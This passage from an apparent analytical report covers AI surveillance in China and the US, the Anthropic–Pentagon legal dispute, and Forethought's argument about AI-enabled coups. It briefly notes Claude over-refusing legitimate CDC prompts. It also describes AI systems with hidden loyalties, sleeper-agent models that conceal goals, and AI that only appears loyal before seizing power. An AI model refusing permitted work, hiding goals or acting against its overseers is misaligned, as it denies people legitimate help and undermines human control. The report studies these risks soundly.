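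These firms were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from another kind of agency. That is a large difference, because only about 1% of firms with such police contracts exported at all. Competitors without contracts did not appear to suffer.

Beraja and colleagues propose that these effects form a feedback loop. Unrest prompts the police to buy facial recognition, the contracts improve the firms' technology, and the better technology strengthens the government, which keeps buying. If they are right, economic and technical progress may increase an autocracy's control over its citizens rather than weaken it.

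However, the study tests each link in the loop separately, not the loop as a whole. It does not show that software written after a contract suppressed unrest better than earlier software. The loop also limits itself, because if the technology prevents unrest, the unrest that triggers purchases becomes rarer. The firms would then need police to buy in quiet times too, or would have to rely on sales to shops and foreign governments. The researchers say that AI supplies only part of China's coercive power, and that repression explains only part of its success in AI.

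### Doubts about the estimates

The evidence that facial recognition purchases reduce unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest increases purchases. Two of the four estimates of the effect on unrest are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The weather-based estimate of the effect on purchases depends partly on how the data are randomly divided. Its median across 100 random divisions was 0.24, compared with 0.38 in the main results, so the simpler estimate of 0.2 seems safer.

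Using weather in this way is controversial because it assumes that weather affects police purchases only through unrest. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and identified 194 possible ways such research could violate that assumption. For example, a storm might damage homes, and a city might respond by buying new equipment of all sorts. Beraja and colleagues accounted for differences in local income and government revenue, and found that weather alone did not predict purchases. But weather alone did not strongly predict unrest either. The method works only when weather is combined with unrest elsewhere in the country, which makes it harder to be sure that it isolates the effect of local unrest.

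The weather also does not randomise which police forces own the technology. A force that buys facial recognition may also recruit informers or put pressure on local employers at the same time. The study rules out some alternative explanations, including extra police hiring, but it has no data on what officers did with the systems. Officers may have used them to arrest organisers, or people may have stayed at home because they feared being recognised.

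Censorship could also distort the count of incidents. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) logged 846 protests in the second quarter of 2026, down 45% from a year earlier, and attributes much of the drop to a censorship campaign that began in February. Freedom House had earlier found that two-thirds of 2,970 posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had disappeared. The data in *AI-tocracy* are older, and the researchers argue that censors then mostly tolerated news of local unrest. They also got similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors would presumably treat differently. Still, if the prefectures with the most facial recognition were also the best at suppressing news, some of the unrest that appears to have been prevented may have gone unrecorded.

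### What language models have added

Since 2023, Chinese companies and agencies have been adding language models to these surveillance systems. Ryan and colleagues traced the change through procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. These sources are good evidence of what agencies ordered and vendors promised, but weaker evidence of how well the technology works.

Automation has gone furthest in censorship. Software scans posts, flags likely violations and deletes banned material within seconds. Because the law requires internet companies to censor their own users, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance built censorship tools that they now sell to smaller firms. As with facial recognition, political demand has created a market, and competition makes the product cheaper. The companies still advertise for human reviewers, who handle satire, coded language and posts in minority languages.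 To cover minority languages, the state is funding models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated aim of monitoring what people say in them.

Chinese chatbots also censor political content. Ryan and colleagues tested Chinese models on 200 politically sensitive images and found restrictions at several layers of the systems. Fergus Ryan makes the broader claim stated in the title of his CIVICUS interview, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026). That would be a direct attack on shared reality, but a test of what chatbots refuse to discuss cannot show what their users come to believe.

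Police use of language models is at an earlier stage. In February 2025 Hangzhou announced that its city management system had added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, to help process data. A county police bureau in Gansu province says its version can analyse suspects' movements and vehicles. The function most relevant to protest is crowd detection, which does not need a language model. One part of Pudong ordered software that detects crowds in real time and raises an alarm.

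In Shanghai, prosecutors use a model trained on more than 200,000 legal documents to recommend whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case against the model's advice must give reasons and submit an approval form. This extra work gives prosecutors a reason not to challenge the model, whereas the Dutch officials' model gave them no reasons they could challenge. Chinese courts were already convicting 99.7% of defendants in 2024, so the software can hardly have created the unfairness. Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI has worsened existing threats in the justice system but has not clearly introduced new ones.

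### Sales to other governments

After *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on 1,636 international surveillance AI deals from 2008 to 2021 for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. China was the seller in 250 and the United States in 215. China's sales were skewed towards autocracies and weak democracies. Neither American surveillance exports nor China's exports of other advanced technology showed this pattern.

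Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest, just as Chinese police forces bought more after unrest at home. These countries' political institutions tended to deteriorate in the same years. The purchases may have contributed to this, but a government that is already becoming more repressive would also be likely to buy surveillance technology.

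The researchers found the deals through company announcements and news reports, so the data leave out secret sales. They also count a small contract the same as a national system, and they end before language models became widespread. For language models, Ryan and colleagues report that China is seeking to use its minority-language monitoring in countries that belong to the Belt and Road, its foreign infrastructure programme, but an intention to export is much weaker evidence than a record of sales.

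### The argument that prediction will fail

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI cannot give autocrats the control they hope for. Their main reason is the base-rate problem that also affects fraud detection. Software that is 99% accurate and scans a million people for ten real opponents of the regime will also flag about 10,000 others. If the police act on every flag, they create new grievances, but if they demand stronger evidence, they miss real opponents. Having people check each alert brings back the staffing problem that the software was meant to solve. Citizens also adapt by wearing masks or using coded language.

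Their main example is China's pandemic controls. A colour code on people's phones determined whether they could travel, and in 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. That November, people in several cities demonstrated with blank sheets of paper despite one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems, and in December the government dropped most of the restrictions.

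This is compatible with *AI-tocracy*, which found a dampening effect, far from complete control. The authorities also detained some of the protesters afterwards, and the technology is best at finding known faces. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at identifying people already on file, but they dispute that it can pick out unknown dissidents from a whole population.

They go too far in claiming that better AI cannot ease the problem. If a second system, also 99% accurate, reviewed the 10,000 false alarms and its errors were independent, about 100 would remain. Language models could make such a review cheap. But the two systems' errors may not be independent, as the hiring studies found, and a second system that makes many of the same mistakes would clear few of the innocent.

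### Facial recognition in US immigration enforcement

The political effects of AI depend on a country's institutions and civil society, according to *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, an essay from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). The United States is a partial test of this claim. Since 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers have used a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to scan people's faces and search government databases. The databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have used them while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

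The privacy group EPIC (2025) notes that people cannot opt out and that the government keeps the data for 15 years, even for US citizens. In a letter to the Department of Homeland Security, EPIC and its allies also objected to treating a match as proof of identity. Customs and Border Protection, which developed the app, does not treat a match as proof and checks identity documents when there is a problem with one.

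There is little evidence of how often the app misidentifies people. A fact sheet from the advocacy group Just Futures Law (2026) links to a news report that the app misidentified one woman twice, but one case cannot establish an error rate. Facia (2026), a company that sells facial recognition, cites Illinois court documents saying the app has been used more than 100,000 times. Even an error rate of one in a thousand would then mean at least 100 mistaken identities.

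The app is also spreading. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes its use in a campaign in Minnesota in early 2026, in which the city of Minneapolis estimates there were 4,000 arrests. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE plans to offer a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies, and *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reports that some local forces already have one. ICE is also linking its separate data systems and using 12 AI applications, according to *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026).

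Surveillance is therefore becoming cheaper under democratic and authoritarian governments alike. An officer in Minneapolis, like one in Hangzhou, can now identify a stranger in the street without asking a question. The two countries differ in how much the public can learn about these systems. Americans know about the app because journalists and campaigners obtained government documents, and because people can sue the government. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) reports that a lawsuit in Maine involving people who had observed ICE operations produced records showing how ICE's data on a person can feed into border screening. In Shanghai, defence lawyers cannot find out how accurate the prosecutors' software is.

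It is uncertain whether these checks are strong enough. The export study is somewhat encouraging, since mature democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI showed no decline in their electoral institutions. But by October 2026, disclosure and litigation had not stopped the American programme from growing, and the reports on it do not measure whether it reduces protest. The supplier may also act as a check, since it can try to rule out domestic surveillance in its contract with the government.

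## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, had such limits in its terms for military use. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that the company drop them. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk, a legal label that bars a supplier from defence work. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether this was lawful. The events are well documented because the government had to file its memos and emails in court, but the two sides still dispute the motive. Anthropic warned that the government could use AI for surveillance, but neither court described a case of this happening.

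### The contract and the deadline

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The most detailed record of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for commercial customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The Pentagon worked under both limits for about two years without calling them a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

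That autumn, officials who wanted Claude on a new military platform asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and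 the second treated it as essential to national security.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred any cloud provider with a Pentagon contract from selling Claude, even to customers that did no military work.

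The formal designation is dated 3 March and rests on two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had written the memo that justified the designation. According to *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), the Washington Post reported on 4 March that the military was using Claude in the war against Iran. On 9 March, Anthropic sued in California over one law and in Washington over the other.

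### The government's case

The government's main argument is that a supplier able to forbid lawful operations is making military policy without democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove the head of a private company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over the armed forces. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the government, makes this argument more carefully. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product on which a mission depends.

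Two incidents made this worry more concrete. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation. The operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to press reports that Anthropic filed in court. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the operation.

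The government's case is also helped by the fact that an AI company's training affects which requests a model will refuse. Makers of most military equipment have no similar influence over its use. A truck's manufacturer, for example, does not decide where it is driven. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, because a restriction meant for the general public was interfering with legitimate government work. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nobody alleged bad intent.

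The Pentagon has also said that it does not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The two limits therefore seem to restrict the Pentagon little in practice, but the objection to a supplier setting them remains. A stated intention also protects less than a contract would, because a later secretary could abandon it without breaking any promise to Anthropic.

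### Anthropic's case

Amodei accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic claimed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. Under this argument, the company is rating the safety of its own product, as a crane maker does when it states a maximum load.

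This is a good reason for a temporary limit, but it gets weaker as models improve, and it doesn't settle who should decide when they are good enough. The Pentagon tests each version of Claude before deploying it, so it could claim to be better placed to decide. Judge Lin's account of the dispute includes no measured error rate for Claude in choosing targets. Such a figure would have helped resolve the matter.

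Anthropic's main argument about surveillance was that a promise to obey the law protects people only as far as the law does. Amodei told Michael that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Reliability was a smaller concern, though Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more information on Americans than a user intended.

### What the state can learn without a warrant

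The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and the police generally need a warrant from a judge to search a home or read private emails. The protection is much weaker for information that people give to a business. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that it did not cover a customer's bank records or the list of numbers a person had dialled. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the court made an exception for the location records that phone companies keep. The police need a warrant to demand a week of these records, because they reveal so much about a person's life.

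*Carpenter* was about records the government had forced a company to hand over, and it did not settle whether an agency could buy similar records. Many phone apps collect their users' location data and sell it to data brokers, who resell it. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it bought such data and did not believe it needed a warrant.

| Information about an American | How the government gets it | Warrant for that person? |
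|---|---|---|
| Text of private emails | Demands it from the provider | Generally yes |
| A week of phone locations | Demands it from the phone company | Yes, since 2018 |
| Phone locations gathered by apps | Buys it from a broker | Agencies have bought it without one |
| Bank records | Demands them from the bank | No, but it needs a subpoena or similar order |
| Public posts and property records | Looks them up | No |
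| Emails to a foreigner under surveillance abroad | Intercepts them | Not to collect them |

Suppose an agency buys a file of phone locations with the names removed. One phone is at the same house every night and at a school every weekday. Property records name the owner of the house, and the school's website lists her as a teacher. On two Saturdays the phone was at a protest, and her public posts explain why she went. The agency has not needed a warrant at any step, yet it now has much the same picture of her life that the Supreme Court sought to protect in 2018.

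An analyst could always have done this for one teacher, but a language model could do it for everyone in the file, so a shortage of staff would no longer limit surveillance. Removing the names gives little protection. A panel advising the US director of national intelligence warned in a report declassified in 2023 that buyers can often identify people in such data by combining it with other data on sale.

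A contract for "any lawful use" would allow all of this wherever the purchases are legal. Anthropic meant its limit on "mass surveillance" to rule this out, but the phrase leaves unclear how many people a search must cover to count, or whether an agency could search the whole file for one suspect's contacts. The government had some reason not to leave such questions to a supplier. The gap in the law is real, but Anthropic's argument does not depend on evidence that the Pentagon planned to exploit it.

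### Two courts and two answers

The early rulings already pointed in different directions. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. On 8 April a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the other designation. As MeriTalk reported, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. The final rulings split in the same way:

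| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence procurement law of 2010 | Supply-chain security law of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts | Covert sabotage or subversion | Manipulating a product to deny a function, for any motive |
| Reason for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
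| Lack of advance notice | Unconstitutional | Harmless error |
| Result | Designation void | Designation upheld |

Judge Lin found almost no support for the claim of danger. The government relied entirely on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that once the Pentagon has deployed a version of Claude, the company can't see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Michael repeated the warning in a court declaration on 17 March but left it out of his next one a week later. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. It argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had told the press.

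Judge Lin concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. She noted that they had raised no supply-chain concern about the company until the dispute became public. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. The timing alone doesn't show whether officials were reacting to the refusal or to the public criticism, because Anthropic made its final refusal in a public statement. Michael's memo is stronger evidence, because it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Anthropic lost on one claim, that the president had exceeded his own powers. Judge Lin also stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

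The majority in Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, applied a broader statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the ruling from a small news site, quotes their central point that the legal test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They accepted that the company's intentions were noble. But Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions, so in their view the risk remained even without a remote off switch. On free speech, they held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

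Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside acts such as sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, so she read the word as covering only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

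Judge Henderson's warning about the effect of the majority's reading seems right, whether or not she is right about the statute. Every AI company changes its models' behaviour through training. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" during the oral argument, a description that fits Anthropic's competitors equally well. Anthropic differed from them in its willingness to enforce a restriction the Pentagon disliked. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, draws a similar conclusion. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), its lawyer Burke Kappler argues that the ruling turns a safeguard against foreign espionage into a possible means of coercing contractors.

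The two courts gave conflicting accounts of why the government acted. Their readings of the statutes could both be right, because the definitions differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December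 2026, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, while Judge Lin's ruling has struck down the other designation and Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

### A company that limits a state, and a state that punishes a company

Anthropic had less power over the Pentagon than the word "veto" suggests. Its two limits were written terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach. If it did, it could complain, go to court or decline to supply the next version. Hegseth also told the company that he had many other vendors, so he could get the capability elsewhere if Anthropic refused.

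A supplier could have much more power in other circumstances. If one company's model were far ahead of the rest, or if the military ran it on the company's own servers, an executive could cut off a government during a crisis. The company's values might also be worse than Anthropic's, or unpopular. The government's democratic argument would then be much harder to answer. These risks alone would lead a sensible state to want at least two suppliers.

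The state's power over Anthropic was large and immediate. Within days, agencies from the Treasury to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had cut off or blocked access to Claude, and more than a hundred business customers had asked the company how the measures would affect them. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its two-year Pentagon agreement. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but by then Judge Lin had blocked most of the measures.

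The size of the penalty matters for the balance of power because other companies saw it. If the government had only ended the contract, it would have kept control of the military and the company would have kept the right to refuse. The wider ban punished the company for refusing. Trade associations told the court that their members feared the same treatment without warning, and 38 people who work on AI said the measures would discourage open debate about its dangers. These are predictions from interested parties, and nobody has measured how many suppliers have since stayed silent.

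The government did not consistently treat Anthropic as a saboteur. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. This suggests that a company with a useful enough product keeps some bargaining power even after the government blacklists it.

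### What rivals and Congress did

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon late on 27 February (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. These terms resemble the two limits over which Anthropic had lost its contract, but Hegseth's January order required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, and a prohibition compatible with that language may forbid only what is already illegal. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He had an interest in criticizing a competitor, but some OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

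One company's refusal does little to prevent surveillance if the state can buy a similar model elsewhere. If all the leading companies had insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon would have had a much harder choice, but each company stood to gain a contract by conceding first.

A law would not have this weakness, because it would bind every agency whichever model it used. It would also address the government's objection that unelected executives should not set policy. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate did not pass it. A 2023 Pentagon directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but did not ban autonomous weapons, and a secretary of defence can rewrite a directive without asking Congress.

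Congress had a formal part in the dispute because the 2010 law required Hegseth to tell several of its committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters that did not discuss any such measures, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the committees did not ask for more. The courts therefore had to decide the dispute under two procurement laws, neither of which specifies what the military may do with AI.

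## How a small group could use AI to seize power

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to another supplier. A leader who wants to overthrow a constitution needs many soldiers, officials and ordinary workers to cooperate, and cannot easily replace them all if they refuse. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could do their work instead. One person or a small group might then take over a country, even an established democracy. Nobody has taken over a country this way. The history of coups supports the claim that leaders need this cooperation, but the rest of the argument is reasoning about AI systems more capable than any that existed when the report appeared.

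### Why those who seize power need helpers

Soldiers or other elites took power by force or the threat of it in more than 200 coups between 1950 and 2010. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes these from executive coups, in which a head of state removes the limits on their own power one by one. Venezuela, for example, was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

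Both kinds of coup depend on cooperation. Most soldiers want to end up on the winning side, so a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power if the rest of the army stayed out of the way. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to remain loyal to the constitution. Controlling the army isn't always enough to keep power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back to a more democratic one. A head of state who attempts an executive coup needs civil servants to carry out orders, and they can refuse, resign or tell a journalist.

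This check often fails. For years, Dutch officials and judges ruined families over a missing signature when they could have refused. But the argument requires only that would-be rulers have sometimes failed, or never tried, because they could not count on obedience.

### What AI would have to replace

The next premise is that AI could do the work of the people who might refuse to help. Forethought considers systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, along with robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. It estimates that by 2030 a leading company could run 1 billion to 10 billion copies of such a system. If each copy worked five times as many hours as a person, together they would do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people.

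That estimate assumes AI needs as much computing as the human brain. If AI needed a hundred times as much, the same computers would do the work of 50 to 500 million people, which is still far more than any army employs. The number of copies therefore matters less to the argument than whether they can do the jobs that people still do in armies and ministries. Their ability to do physical work is more doubtful. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but it accepts that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task.

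Automating part of the army could be enough for a ruler to seize power if a small force can succeed while the rest of the army hesitates.

A leader has to earn soldiers' loyalty and can lose it, whereas a developer decides in training whose instructions an AI system will follow. The danger of a coup is therefore unusual among AI risks, because it remains even if developers succeed in making AI obedient. A system that reliably does what its controllers intend will also do so if they intend a coup. If developers fail, a leader might still attempt a coup with systems that only appear loyal, and later lose power to them.

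### Three conditions that raise the risk

The most visible danger is AI that openly obeys one leader. In one of the report's scenarios, a country under threat hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots to replace its soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear guidance on which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order. Nobody is planning a coup when the army buys them. The head of state, as commander of the armed forces, has a respectable reason to want obedience, and military officers have good reason to distrust a weapon that decides for itself which orders are lawful. It is also hard to write a rule for a constitutional crisis, when a court and a president disagree about what the law requires.

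Hidden loyalty would be harder to prevent. An AI system might appear to serve an army or a ministry while secretly working for someone else. Forethought considers the head of an AI company the person most likely to create such a system. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, systems with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to the next generation. It could then reach government systems long after anyone had a chance to notice it being introduced.

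There is some small-scale evidence for this. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they get a chance to act on it. In 2025, however, Forethought judged that such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that inserting it into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult. It worries that this could become easier, because fewer people will watch the development process as AI takes it over, and outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing. Detection methods will improve too, and Forethought accepts that they might keep up.

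The remaining condition, exclusive access, could be dangerous even if no army or ministry used AI. If everyone had equally capable systems, each group could use them to counter the others, but Forethought expects access to narrow. Rising costs may force companies out of the race, the first company to automate AI research may pull ahead, and a government may merge the leading projects into one for security. Inside a company, AI may replace the researchers who now need access, and managers may restrict a dangerous model to a few people, though a chief executive could still demand unrestricted use.

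These conditions reinforce one another. An obedient AI workforce could build hidden loyalties into later systems, and exclusive access would leave outsiders less able to find them. If an army bought most of its AI from one company, a single hidden loyalty could affect all of those systems at once. This would be a correlated failure, as in the hiring example where ten employers relied on one tool.

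### An attempt to put numbers on it

Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates about a 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people will gain control of the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. "Controlling the future" means that the group can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it, which is much more power than a coup in one country would give.

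Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both conditions will hold would put the risk from such worlds at about 11.5%. The estimate leaves out worlds in which power concentrates without anyone deliberately seizing it.

Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. In one of the two largest, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Torges gives this a probability of 2–10%. Autocracies are behind in most respects, but they could catch up by stealing technology, investing heavily or putting AI to use faster. If superintelligence takes longer to arrive, industrial and state capacity may matter more, and Torges expects autocracies to have an advantage there. The other large route is an alliance between the head of a democratic government and a leading AI company. Torges also considers a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states, a possibility that earlier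 work had left out.

Routes that involve only the head of an AI company come to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. That person would have to get past the government of the company's home country, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Anthropic's experience supports part of this, since federal agencies abandoned its products within days of a presidential order, although the company had only insisted on two contract terms. An alliance with the government removes this obstacle and combines the company's AI with the government's legal authority and army.

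Torges acknowledges that the ranges combine "gut estimates" with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The total is the sum of the ranges' midpoints. Adding them makes sense because only one group can end up in control, but the ranges are wide. The autocratic route, for example, has a midpoint of six percentage points and a range of two to ten.

The estimate for nearly every route also depends on an assumed 70% chance that a single country could gain enough advantage to dominate all the others. If the true figure were 35%, most of the total would halve. The 23% is best read as one informed person's opinion. The reasons for ranking governments above companies are more useful than the number, because readers can check them against how governments and companies behave.

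### Wealth and confusion as routes to power

A sudden seizure is only one way power could become concentrated. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three routes: power grabs, economic forces, and interference with people's ability to understand what is happening.

The economic route to power depends on where a government gets its income. Democratic governments benefit financially from looking after their citizens, because healthy and educated workers pay more tax. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, that incentive would disappear. Something similar often happens in countries rich in oil or minerals, where governments can rely on income from the resource and become less accountable to their people.

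AI could also help people turn money into power faster. Today, a billionaire who wants a million more workers has to find, persuade and organise them, but with capable enough AI would need only more computers. In the extreme case, one country or company might become richer than the rest of the world combined. At present, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

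The third route, which 80,000 Hours calls the least studied, would damage shared reality. People will depend on AI advisers if events move too fast to follow unaided, and those advisers may favour the companies that built them. Powerful people could also hide what their systems can do, or run AI-assisted campaigns to persuade individual legislators.

Hadshar thinks the routes are most dangerous together, because wealth buys political influence, confusion prevents an organised response, and a power grab gives its leaders control over both money and information. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described a scenario in which the United States still holds elections but a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. Political parties use biased AI to pick candidates who suit the technology companies, and voters without jobs choose whichever candidate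 offers the best handouts. This scenario is a story with no measurements behind it. The experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which route matters most.

### Whether rivals, governments or the public would prevent it

Several AI companies of similar strength could restrain one another, since each could detect and counter what the others' systems were doing. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But Cotra argues that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months could mean a much larger gap in ability.

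The strength of Cotra's reply depends on how much AI speeds up its own development, and 80,000 Hours lists a weak speed-up among the main reasons why power might stay distributed. Suppose a company is three months behind the leader. If a measure of capability doubles every year, the company has 84% of the leader's capability, but if it doubles every month, the company has 12.5%. Keeping the companies level on purpose would be difficult, and Cotra points out that a close race leaves them less time to make their systems safe. Competition between AI companies also does little to restrain a head of state, who might command AI from all of them.

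The objection that governments would stop an ambitious company is strong, and Torges's low estimate for companies depends on it. But it holds only if the government notices in time and can act without the company's help. Cotra describes a case in which the government could not act, because the police and the army had come to rely entirely on one company's AI. A government strong enough to control every AI company is also a danger, and 80,000 Hours concedes that closer oversight of companies could make it easier for officials to seize power. On Torges's estimates, the objection is right about companies, but most of the risk remains.

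Hadshar treats public resistance as the strongest objection. Almost everyone, including most of today's rich and powerful, would lose if a few people took control, so they have a strong reason to stop it. But they might not manage to act together. AI may develop faster than courts and legislatures can respond, and a permanent shift of power may look like ordinary corruption until it is too late to stop. War or unemployment may distract people, and the people taking control could make other powerful people rich enough to stop objecting. Nobody knows how likely these outcomes are. Employees are an important safeguard for now, because they see what their company is doing and can tell reporters. A company that replaced most of its researchers with AI would have far fewer such witnesses.

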